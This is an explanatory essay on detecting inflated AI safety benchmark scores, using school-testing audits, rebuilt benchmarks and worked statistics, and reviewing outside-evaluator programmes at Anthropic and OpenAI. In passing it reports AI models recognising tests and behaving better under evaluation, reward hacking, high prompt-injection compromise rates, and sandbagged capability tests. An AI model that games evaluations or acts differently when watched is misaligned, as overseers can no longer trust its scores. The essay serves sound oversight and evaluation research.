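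Unless a hosted test runs on neutral computers, a regulator should assume that it is no longer secret after its first use. The regulator can replace questions that are cheap to write, such as harmful requests in everyday language, after each use. Questions about virology or advanced hacking require rare experts and are too expensive to replace each time, so the regulator has a stronger reason to insist on neutral computers for them.

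## How can inflated scores be detected?

A regulator can look for score inflation by giving the model an audit test, which covers the same domain as the required test but which nobody has prepared for. If the model has become safer in general, its scores should rise on both tests. If only the score on the required test rises, most of the gain is probably inflation.

Koretz (2015) reasons in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* that a gain on one sample of the domain should roughly reappear on another sample designed for the same purpose. School researchers compare gains rather than scores because two tests are rarely equally hard.

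An audit for inflated scores has to come after the law attaches consequences to the test. According to *Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook for testing specialists, validity evidence gathered when little depended on a test isn't enough to justify using it for accountability.

### Kentucky and Texas

Most school studies use the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) as the audit test. NAEP tests a sample of pupils across the US and has no consequences for them or their teachers, so schools rarely prepare for it.

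In the early 1990s Kentucky introduced a state test, KIRIS, with rewards and sanctions for schools. Pupils mostly had to write out answers or carry out tasks, so the test was not easy to drill for. The legislature also required it to reflect NAEP's framework, which made NAEP an unusually good audit. Within two years, Koretz reports, fourth-grade reading scores had risen by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on KIRIS but not at all on NAEP. The KIRIS gain would take an average pupil past about 77 percent of the original group. Koretz and Barron's 1998 RAND study, *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, found that after three years the mathematics gains were about four times as large on KIRIS as on NAEP.

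*Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) similarly reports that Kentucky teachers credited the early gains in their own schools much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

Texas had an even more famous success, which the press called the "Texas miracle". Pupils had to pass the state test, TAAS, to finish high school, and the results affected teachers' evaluations. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared gains on TAAS with gains on NAEP. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on TAAS, depending on the ethnic group, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP. Fourth-grade mathematics scores on NAEP rose more than reading scores did, by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations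 between 1992 and 1996, and faster than in the country as a whole. Some of the improvement was therefore real, although the TAAS gains were still much larger.

The score gap between black and white pupils also changed differently on the two tests. It widened slightly on NAEP but shrank on TAAS, where it ended up about half as large as on NAEP. Klein and colleagues think that schools with many poor and minority pupils may have spent more time on narrow test preparation. Some of the strongest pupils may also have reached the top of the TAAS scale, which would narrow the gap artificially.

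In a smaller study, Klein and colleagues gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after TAAS. Pupils' scores on TAAS mathematics and the other mathematics test had a correlation of 0.46. But the schools' averages on those two tests had a correlation of only 0.02, almost zero, while their averages on the three added tests correlated with one another at 0.71 to 0.88. TAAS could therefore help to identify the better pupils, but not the better schools. The 20 schools were not a representative sample, and Klein and colleagues are reluctant to generalise from them. If safety benchmarks behave the same way, a score might help to distinguish better and worse versions of one developer's model but be of little use for judging which developer's models are safer.

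Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* objects that scores will naturally rise faster on a test that follows the state's curriculum than on a general one. This objection is somewhat persuasive for Texas, since Klein and colleagues didn't compare the content of the two tests in detail. It is much weaker for Kentucky, where the state test was supposed to follow NAEP.

In 2001, a panel convened by NAEP's governing board argued that any growth on NAEP should be enough to confirm growth on a state test, because the tests differ in format and difficulty. Koretz and Béguin (2010) reply in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* that format is usually not part of what a test is meant to measure, so a gain that disappears when the format changes is a sign of inflation. A developer whose model fails a reworded safety test could also object that the tests differ in format,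 and the same reply would apply.

### How large is the usual gap?

Researchers studied Kentucky and Texas partly because the gains there were so large, so these states are a poor guide to the average. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) provides the best recent estimate. It compares state tests with NAEP between 2009 and 2024, leaving out periods in which a state changed its test. State scores rose faster than NAEP scores by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. The gap per two years works out at about 0.09 to 0.17 in Texas reading and about 0.75 in Kentucky reading. Even the 0.05 gap may partly reflect differences in what the tests cover.

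NAEP's two-year trends had a reliability of only 0.49, so about half of the variation between states was noise. A regulator who audits with a small test has the same problem. In some cases, Reardon and colleagues could estimate the true NAEP trend better from statistically corrected state results than from NAEP's measured trend. The required test is therefore still useful after an audit has found it inflated, provided the regulator knows roughly by how much.

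Scores can become inflated even without heavy penalties. The earliest study that Koretz cites, from 1991, was a randomised experiment in a district where teachers felt strong pressure to raise scores but faced no formal sanctions. Four years after the district changed its tests, third-grade mathematics scores were inflated by half a school year.

### Audit questions inside the main test

A separate audit test isn't always available. Klein and colleagues, for example, couldn't check eighth-grade reading because of NAEP's timetable. Pupils may also try less hard on an audit they know has no consequences, and the resulting gap in scores can look like inflation. Koretz and Béguin therefore propose "self-monitoring assessments", which mix audit questions into the high-stakes test.

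Some audit questions would cover parts of the domain that the ordinary questions leave out. Others would present familiar material in an unfamiliar style. For example, a test-preparation book in Massachusetts advised pupils to memorise the 3-4-5 and 5-12-13 triangles because questions on Pythagoras' theorem nearly always have whole-number answers. A suitable audit question would have an answer that isn't a whole number and let pupils use a calculator. In the refusal test, the audit questions might be requests in a language the test omits, or the usual requests without their stock openings.

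Koretz and Béguin describe five designs, which differ mainly in when the audit questions enter the test. If examiners include audit questions from the first year, they learn how hard these are compared with the ordinary questions before anyone has coached pupils, so any gap that opens later between the two is easy to interpret. But examiners have to guess which patterns teachers will exploit, and teachers may notice the audit questions.

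Examiners who wait a few years can study the preparation books and write audit questions that target the patterns teachers use. But by then they can't tell how much harder the audit questions would have been without coaching. Anchor questions repeated from earlier years don't solve this, because coaching may have made them easier too. Examiners can still check whether the gap between scores on regular and audit questions is larger in schools whose scores rose fastest. Koretz and Barron did this in Kentucky with reused and new questions, and found a modest relationship in three of four mathematics comparisons and none in reading.

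Another solution is to give both kinds of question to pupils in a different state, who have no stake in the test. Their results show how hard the questions are for uncoached pupils. This method requires cooperation from schools that gain nothing from it, and it works only if pupils in both states find the same questions hard. Cooperation is less of an obstacle with AI models, because a regulator can download uncoached models and run them.

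Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, tried the idea by putting audit questions in New York's mathematics tests for three grades. Score inflation there was already well known, since eighth-grade mathematics scores on the state test had risen nearly seven times as much in three years as NAEP scores had in the surrounding four. In many of the trials, the gap between ordinary and audit questions was related to things that earlier research had linked to coaching, such as a school's poverty or a pupil's having just missed the "proficient" mark the year before. A number of other trials found no such relationship. Each pupil saw few audit questions in two of the three studies (at most four in one of them), so these results are only weak evidence against the method, but it is still unproven. A developer whose model has narrowly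 failed is in a similar position to the pupils who just missed the mark. If that model passes a month later, a regulator with money for only a few audits should probably use one to check it.

### Rebuilt AI benchmarks

AI researchers have done similar audits by rebuilding well-known benchmarks. The classic example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs long used to compare image-recognition models. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs than on the original test set.

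The models' rankings hardly changed on the new photographs. A model that was one point better on the old test was, on average, slightly more than one point better on the new one. If years of tuning to the old photographs had caused the drop in scores, the newest models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were a little harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later traced most of the drop to a statistical bias in how the new photographs had been chosen. After they corrected for it, about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

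*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), by Zhang, Da and colleagues, compares models' scores on the GSM8K mathematics benchmark with their scores on GSM1k, a set of more than 1,000 new problems that people wrote to match GSM8K in difficulty and number of steps. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and in several families the drop appeared at almost every model size. The scores of the leading models of the time barely fell. A difference in difficulty can't easily explain such an uneven pattern. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the GSM8K problems also tended to drop further, which suggests that some had partly memorised them.

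Both studies tested models that are now obsolete. A newer method is to alter existing questions automatically, which takes much less work than writing new ones. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025) changed the numbers and variables in 100 problems from a university mathematics competition. OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest model in that study, scored about 42 percent on the originals and about 22 percent on the variations.

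When a benchmark has public and hidden parts, comparing a model's scores on the two gives a rough check for inflation without building a new version of the benchmark. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 than in the official test, but this doesn't establish inflation because the public games may be easier.

Safety benchmarks seem to have rarely been rebuilt in published work. The nearest equivalent is Anthropic's finding that training on near-copies of the blackmail test greatly reduced misconduct in the test but not in a broader audit. A large gap between a model's results on AILuminate's practice prompts and on the benchmark's hidden prompts would also be a warning sign, though a developer that prepared for the published definitions could inflate both results. Safety tests are harder to rebuild than mathematics tests because somebody has to judge whether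 each answer is harmful. If the new test uses a stricter judge, the model's original score will look inflated even when only the marking has changed.

### A worked example

Suppose a law requires a refusal test of 1,000 requests, and a regulator writes a new test of the same size. The regulator also runs some reference models that nobody has tuned to the required test. The figures are illustrative.

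| | Required test | Fresh test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated model | 96% | 84% | 12 points |
| Reference models (average) | 80% | 78% | 2 points |

The reference models' drop suggests that the fresh test is 2 points harder. Subtracting it gives the estimated inflation:

(96 − 84) − (80 − 78) = 10 points

Chance in the choice of requests affects all four scores. The variance of a score p on n requests is p(1 − p)/n. If the four errors are independent, and the reference average is treated as the score of one model, the standard error of the estimate is:

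√[(0.96 × 0.04 + 0.84 × 0.16 + 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.78 × 0.22) / 1,000] ≈ 0.022

The standard error is about 2.2 points, so the 95 percent interval for the inflation runs from roughly 5.6 to 14.4 points. The true uncertainty is usually smaller, because models tend to fail on the same hard requests and so their errors are not quite independent.

The regulator can also estimate the model's uninflated score on the required test as 84 + 2, or 86 percent, with an interval from about 82 to 90. If the pass mark is 95, the model should have failed. The estimate doesn't show whether the developer drilled the model on purpose or the requests leaked into its training data, so it would justify withholding the permit but not accusing the developer of cheating.

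An audit needs many questions. With 100 in each test, the standard error would be 7.1 points and the interval would run from about −4 to 24, so the regulator couldn't rule out zero inflation. To detect inflation of only 3 points, each test would need roughly 2,200 questions. Writing that many is feasible for everyday harmful requests but hardly for questions that only a few experts can write.

### What can mislead an audit

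The ImageNet case shows that scores can drop because a fresh test is harder, which can look like inflation. Subtracting the reference models' drop corrects for this, but works less well near the top of the scale. The reference models' failures rose from 200 to 220 in 1,000, which is a 2-point drop in score but a 10% rise in failures. If the regulated model's 40 failures also rose by 10%, to 44, the harder test would lower its score by only 0.4 points. The estimated inflation would then be 11.6 points instead of 10. Neither calculation is clearly right, so a regulator should report both and be cautious when its decision depends on which one it uses.

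The reference models may be unsuitable. Suppose their developers had also trained them on the required test, and the models scored 85 on it instead of 80. Their drop would be 7 points, and the estimated inflation of the regulated model would shrink from 10 points to 5. Very weak reference models cause the opposite error on a multiple-choice test. A model that guesses among four options scores about 25 percent however hard the questions are, so its score won't fall when the fresh test is harder. Using several reference models from different developers helps. If one drops by 9 points and another gains 3, their results give conflicting estimates of how hard the fresh test is, and the interval above is too narrow.

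A fresh test can also miss inflation if it shares the required test's weaknesses, such as its stock openings. GSM1k deliberately copied the style of GSM8K, so it could expose memorised problems but not the effect of training on similar ones. Koretz and Béguin suspect that Koretz and Barron underestimated inflation in Kentucky because the new questions resembled the old ones. An auditor should therefore vary both topics and style, and report the results for each kind of variation separately.

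Comparing scores on the original test and a fresh one won't reveal inflation if the model recognises both as tests and behaves better in both. An auditor could build the fresh test from real conversations, with the users' permission, so that it looks less like an evaluation. Reports of the model's behaviour after release can also reveal inflated scores, but they come too late to prevent rare and serious harms.

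The test conditions have to match as well. A poor set-up can lower a model's score, much as pupils may do worse on a test without consequences because they lose interest. The choice of harness alone changed GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points. If a developer used the better harness for a required test and a regulator used the worse one for the audit, that difference would look like inflation.

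### Auditing a low score

These methods are meant to detect scores that are too high, but on a test of dangerous capabilities the developer usually wants a low score. Fresh questions may not reveal that the developer tested the model half-heartedly. Suppose a law sets a trigger at 60 percent on a hacking test, and a developer reports 57 percent after giving the model basic tools and one attempt per task. A regulator that runs fresh tasks in the same way might get 56 percent, but the two results would agree only because both tests were equally weak.

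The regulator needs a different audit, in which another team tries harder to bring out the model's abilities by using better tools, more attempts and fine-tuning. The audit can use the same tasks, as long as the answers haven't leaked. If this team gets 75 percent, the developer's result was 18 points too low and the model is over the trigger. The regulator doesn't have to subtract anything for reference models, because an attacker could make the same effort.

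Reference models matter if the regulator wants to know whether the developer deliberately ran a weak test, because extra training can also improve honest models, as Taylor and colleagues found in their auditing game. Suppose stronger methods raise the developer's model's score by 15 points. If they raise other models' scores by as much, the developer's test was probably no weaker than usual, but if the others gain only 3 points, the regulator has reason to ask the developer to explain the difference.

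Fresh questions still have one use here. They can catch a developer that removed only the documents behind a benchmark's questions from its training data. On a biology test, for example, its model might score 30 percent on the required questions and 55 percent on the fresh ones, while reference models scored about the same on both. The regulator would then know that the developer had removed the answers to the test and left the rest of the dangerous knowledge in place.

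## Who should design and run the tests, and what should depend on them?

An audit can expose a misleading score only if the auditor has access to the model, tests it properly and is free to publish the result. Somebody has to design the test, run it, pay for it and decide what happens as a result. A developer that does all four can distort the outcome in several ways, and giving one of these roles to an outsider prevents only some of them.

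### The four roles

When an outsider designs the test, the developer can't choose an easier question format or leave out a language, such as Swahili, or a risk that its model handles badly. The developer can still train the model on the questions if it sees them. If it runs the test itself, it can also give the model weak tools or report only the best of 20 model versions.

An outsider who runs the test controls the tools, the number of attempts and how cheating is handled, and can keep the questions secret. The developer can still submit a specially prepared version of the model, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena. The test may also be easy if the developer designed it, even if the outsider runs it well.

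Evaluators are less willing to report bad results when the company they are testing pays them, because they may lose the client. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private firms to check their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that these auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In an experiment, some factories were instead randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central fund, and other inspectors sometimes rechecked their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the payment alone mattered.

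When a regulator decides what happens after a test result, the developer can't change a threshold as its model approaches it. But a regulator that takes over only this decision gives the developer more reason to game the score. A developer that makes its own decisions can release a model after a bad result and explain why, but one that needs a permit can't release the model without a good enough score. A law that gives the decision to a regulator should therefore also have the regulator design or run the test.

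### Audits in laws and codes

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on what developers publish about themselves. Companies usually hire and pay their own auditors. If Illinois's audits work that way, the Gujarat results suggest that the state should recheck a sample of them. A yearly audit can also miss a lot, since a model may change several times between audits.

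Two California bills from 2025 concern the auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits. Developers could choose which body to approach, so these bodies might compete for customers by being lenient. AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency and give the public a way to report their misconduct, but it wouldn't oblige any developer to hire one. Neither bill would follow the Gujarat experiment in having the state assign auditors.

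Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories should bring in qualified independent evaluators, whom they choose, before releasing a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search early and find nobody suitable. After release, a signatory should give some outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, and it may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings in good faith. This helps prevent some half-hearted testing because outsiders can look for abilities that the developer missed, though the signatory decides which applicants qualify for access.

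The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, has a looser clause. The signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and the companies have so far chosen their own evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI both link their new programmes to it, although the two programmes give evaluators very different levels of access. The clause evidently gives each company wide discretion over what counts as an independent assessment.

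### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as its employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would do the same. By 15 October, Anthropic had begun giving METR this access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees can use systems roughly equivalent to those Anthropic's own risk assessment teams use.

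Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a non-profit working on biological risks, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, but needs approval to publish its review. When a review needs approval, readers who see a favourable one can't tell whether an unfavourable one would have been published.

On 16 November, OpenAI named four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI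 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares Goodfire's role to contract work and cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

The terms that METR has at Anthropic are considerably better than those in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve its staff |
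| Money | METR accepts no payment but uses Anthropic's equipment and offices | Transluce accepts no payment, and OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Access | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | A few models, selected tests and past transcripts for six weeks, with anything further at OpenAI's discretion |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on models used only inside the company |

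Transluce acknowledges that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But the restriction on internal models prevents Transluce from using the public report to warn about a model before its release, when a warning would be most useful.

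Apollo's six staff will spend four months at OpenAI. OpenAI may not demand redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to an NPR report reposted in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An employee who wants to report a manipulated test is unlikely to come forward on those terms. OpenAI said that no standards yet exist for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

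Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say on much of its scope. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it is not a neutral critic, but the published terms support the point. Mowshowitz is more favourable. He praises the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to start the programme, but he also concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise.

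ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo will see training data and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. Even with this limited access, Apollo could discover whether a model behaves well on a test because OpenAI trained it on near-copies of that test, something no outside test can show. Under both companies' programmes, though, the company still decides whether to release its models.

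OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could use. But a developer could use the time to block only the reported examples, so evaluators should publish the original result alongside a result from new examples.

### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

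Gray Swan, an AI security company, tests models from many developers without waiting to be asked. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in late 2026, compares them on 17 measures. Gray Swan says it funds its public assessments itself and keeps editorial control, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. But it developed 12 of the tests with Nvidia, which makes AI models as well as chips.

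Nvidia's own model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, did very badly in tests of indirect prompt injection, in which attackers hide malicious instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page. Across 15 attacks, the chance of compromising it was 94.3 percent, compared with 2.3 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Fakti.bg gives 64.7 percent for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

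Publishing this result is good evidence that Gray Swan doesn't suppress bad news about a partner. It is weaker evidence about the design of the tests, because a partner could influence which risks are tested. A better check of the design would compare how Nvidia's models rank on the 12 joint tests with how they rank on the other five. If they did much better on the joint tests, Nvidia might have steered the choice of tests towards its strengths, though its models might also just be good in those areas.

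The tracker also shows how much the choice of measure matters. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the worst reported rate of reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the assigned task), at 62.8 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the best rate, 0.8 percent, in 25 scenarios. If a developer could choose whether a legal trigger measured reward hacking or prompt injection, it could improve its position without changing its model.

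### Separate tests for rewards and for progress

Even an independent agency can get misleading results if it uses one test for two purposes. *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System to Pursue Two Objectives*, by the economist Derek Neal (2013), describes this problem in schools, where officials use the same tests to measure changes in pupils' achievement and to reward or punish teachers. Measuring change requires tests that stay similar from year to year, so teachers can predict the questions and coach pupils for them. This coaching can distort the measures of both pupils' achievement and teachers' performance. Neal therefore recommends a separate test for each purpose.

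The test of progress can keep its format and repeat some questions because its results have no consequences for teachers, while the test that determines rewards can change its format every year. In *Pay for Percentile* (2012), Gadi Barlevy and Neal propose paying teachers according to how their pupils rank against similar pupils on the same test. Only the ranking counts, so examiners don't have to match the difficulty of last year's test.

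An AI regulator could likewise keep one stable, low-stakes test to track whether models are becoming safer, and use changing tests for release decisions. The stable test would also serve as an audit test. But ranking models is a poor basis for release decisions, because the best of five models may still be dangerous. The regulator would need an absolute pass mark and, as with other fresh tests, would have to use reference models to measure the difficulty of each new version of the test.

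Even if the legal stakes of the stable test are low, newspapers could rank companies by their scores. Companies would then have a reason to train for the test, as they did for Chatbot Arena. The agency could reduce this pressure by publishing industry-wide averages instead of each company's score.

### Making developers defend the evidence

Some proposals would change what a developer can gain from a test score. Barnett and Thiergart, for example, propose that developers justify the assumptions behind a test. A developer would then gain much less from a weak hacking test, because outside experts would ask why the test's tools were good enough.

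Barnett and Thiergart's longest list of assumptions concerns models that don't exist yet. Developers look for precursors, which are abilities that should appear before a dangerous one, and plan to stop when they find them. This works only if the precursor comes first, and early enough. Suppose a developer tests whenever the computation used in training has quadrupled. If the precursor appears just after one test, and the dangerous ability appears when computation has doubled since then, the developer will find both at the next test. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can rigorously justify assuming a large enough gap.

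Their rule that development must stop without an adequate justification might therefore, if applied literally, halt every leading developer. A government unwilling to do that would be tempted to accept weak justifications, and developers might get better at writing justifications than at testing. The proposal looks more workable for misuse, where the assumptions are easier to justify.

A regulator can also replace a single score with several kinds of evidence. Apollo's work at OpenAI will examine four claims: that training didn't reward subverting safeguards, that strong tests don't elicit such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Training a model to pass a test wouldn't remove incidents from the records of its use. If each check missed a dangerous model 20 percent of the time and their errors were independent, all four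 would miss it about once in 600 cases. The risk is higher than that because OpenAI supplies the evidence for all four.

Developers also need a reason to report bad results. Suppose that reporting one costs a developer 20 in delays, and that hiding it brings a fine of 100 if the regulator finds out. If the chance of discovery is 10 percent, hiding the result costs only 10 on average. Evaluators inside the company might raise that chance to 30 percent, and hiding the result would then cost more on average than reporting it. The regulator could also lower the cost of reporting, for example by not fining developers that promptly disclose a problem and fix it. That protection shouldn't cover developers that release the model unchanged, and the law would still need to require thorough testing, or developers could avoid bad results by not looking for them.

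### Making unsafe developers stay away

A regulator may be able to design a licence that only developers of safe models want. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) analyses a system in which a developer pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence that limits its earnings according to test evidence. The developer knows more about its model than the regulator does, so the terms should make a developer with an unsafe model expect to lose money.

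In one experiment, the fee is 15. Under the simplest kind of licence, a developer earns the maximum of 250 if its model passes and nothing if it fails. An unsafe developer has no reason to enter if its chance of passing is at most 15/250, or 6 percent.

Suppose a safe model must refuse more than 95 percent of harmful requests, and the regulator tests this with 1,000 random, secret requests and a pass mark of 96.2 percent. A model that refuses exactly 95 percent will pass about 4 percent of the time, so its developer can expect to earn about 11, less than the fee. A model that refuses 97 percent will pass about 94 percent of the time and earn about 234 on average. Submitting more versions doesn't help either if developers must pay for every attempt, because the developer of the 95 percent model would pay about 340 in fees, on average, before passing once.

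Singh and colleagues prove that such a system can separate all safe models from all unsafe ones only if every random mixture of unsafe models also counts as unsafe. Statisticians call a set with this property a credal set if it also includes its boundary. Many ordinary safety rules don't meet the mixture condition. Suppose a law requires models to refuse more than 95 percent of harmful requests in both English and Hindi. One model refuses 100 percent in English and 92 percent in Hindi, and another does the reverse. Both fail, but a service that sends each request to either model with equal chance refuses 96 percent in each language and passes, though neither model has improved. A user who repeats a request may reach the model that is weaker in that language.

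If the regulator counted all such mixtures as unsafe, an honest developer with a single model that refuses 96 percent in both languages could not qualify either, because from outside its model looks the same as a mixture. In this example, a model would need to average more than 97.5 percent across the two languages to qualify. The regulator could instead require only a good average, but that would admit a model with a serious weakness in one language.

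How well the system works also depends on the size of the fee. If a model can earn $10 billion and the fee is $10 million, the fee works only if unsafe models pass no more than once in 1,000 attempts, which requires a very reliable test. The calculation assumes that developers respond to expected profit and that the score accurately measures safety. If a developer has trained on the test requests, an unsafe model may pass nearly every time, and the fee won't deter the developer. The system therefore complements secret questions and independent testing but doesn't replace them.

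### Objections to independent testing

Independent evaluators still need the developer's cooperation. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so money is not its main weakness. But it depends on developers for access, and they may not readmit an evaluator that publishes harsh findings. Mother Jones reports that when two METR employees and another researcher investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, they initially had two days on site and eventually six. A legal right of access would help more than another source of funding. The European Commission already has such a right for its own experts, backed by fines.

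In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) accept that companies dominate the design of tests but question whether they have the right expertise. Defenders of testing by developers often argue that developers employ most of the people who understand the models, but knowing how to get the best performance from a model is different from knowing whether its answers violate someone's privacy or civil rights. Abdu and Jacobs also warn that calling these tests "standards" suggests an agreement among experts that may not exist. It would be sensible for developers to explain how to operate a model and for specialists in each risk to decide what to test.

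Outsiders can also have too much to read. In the Hugging Face investigation, they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. Longer access would help, and so would developers keeping records in a form that others can check.

The objection to lowering the stakes of a test is that developers then have less reason to improve. In the worked example of tested and untested safety work, cutting the stake from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces tested work by a quarter and increases untested work by half. A regulator should therefore keep strong consequences where the test covers nearly everything that matters, as an inspection of image marks might. For weapons and hacking, where an attacker looks for whatever the test missed, a regulator has more reason to attach the heaviest penalties to hiding results or testing badly,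 and to treat a good score as only part of the case for release.
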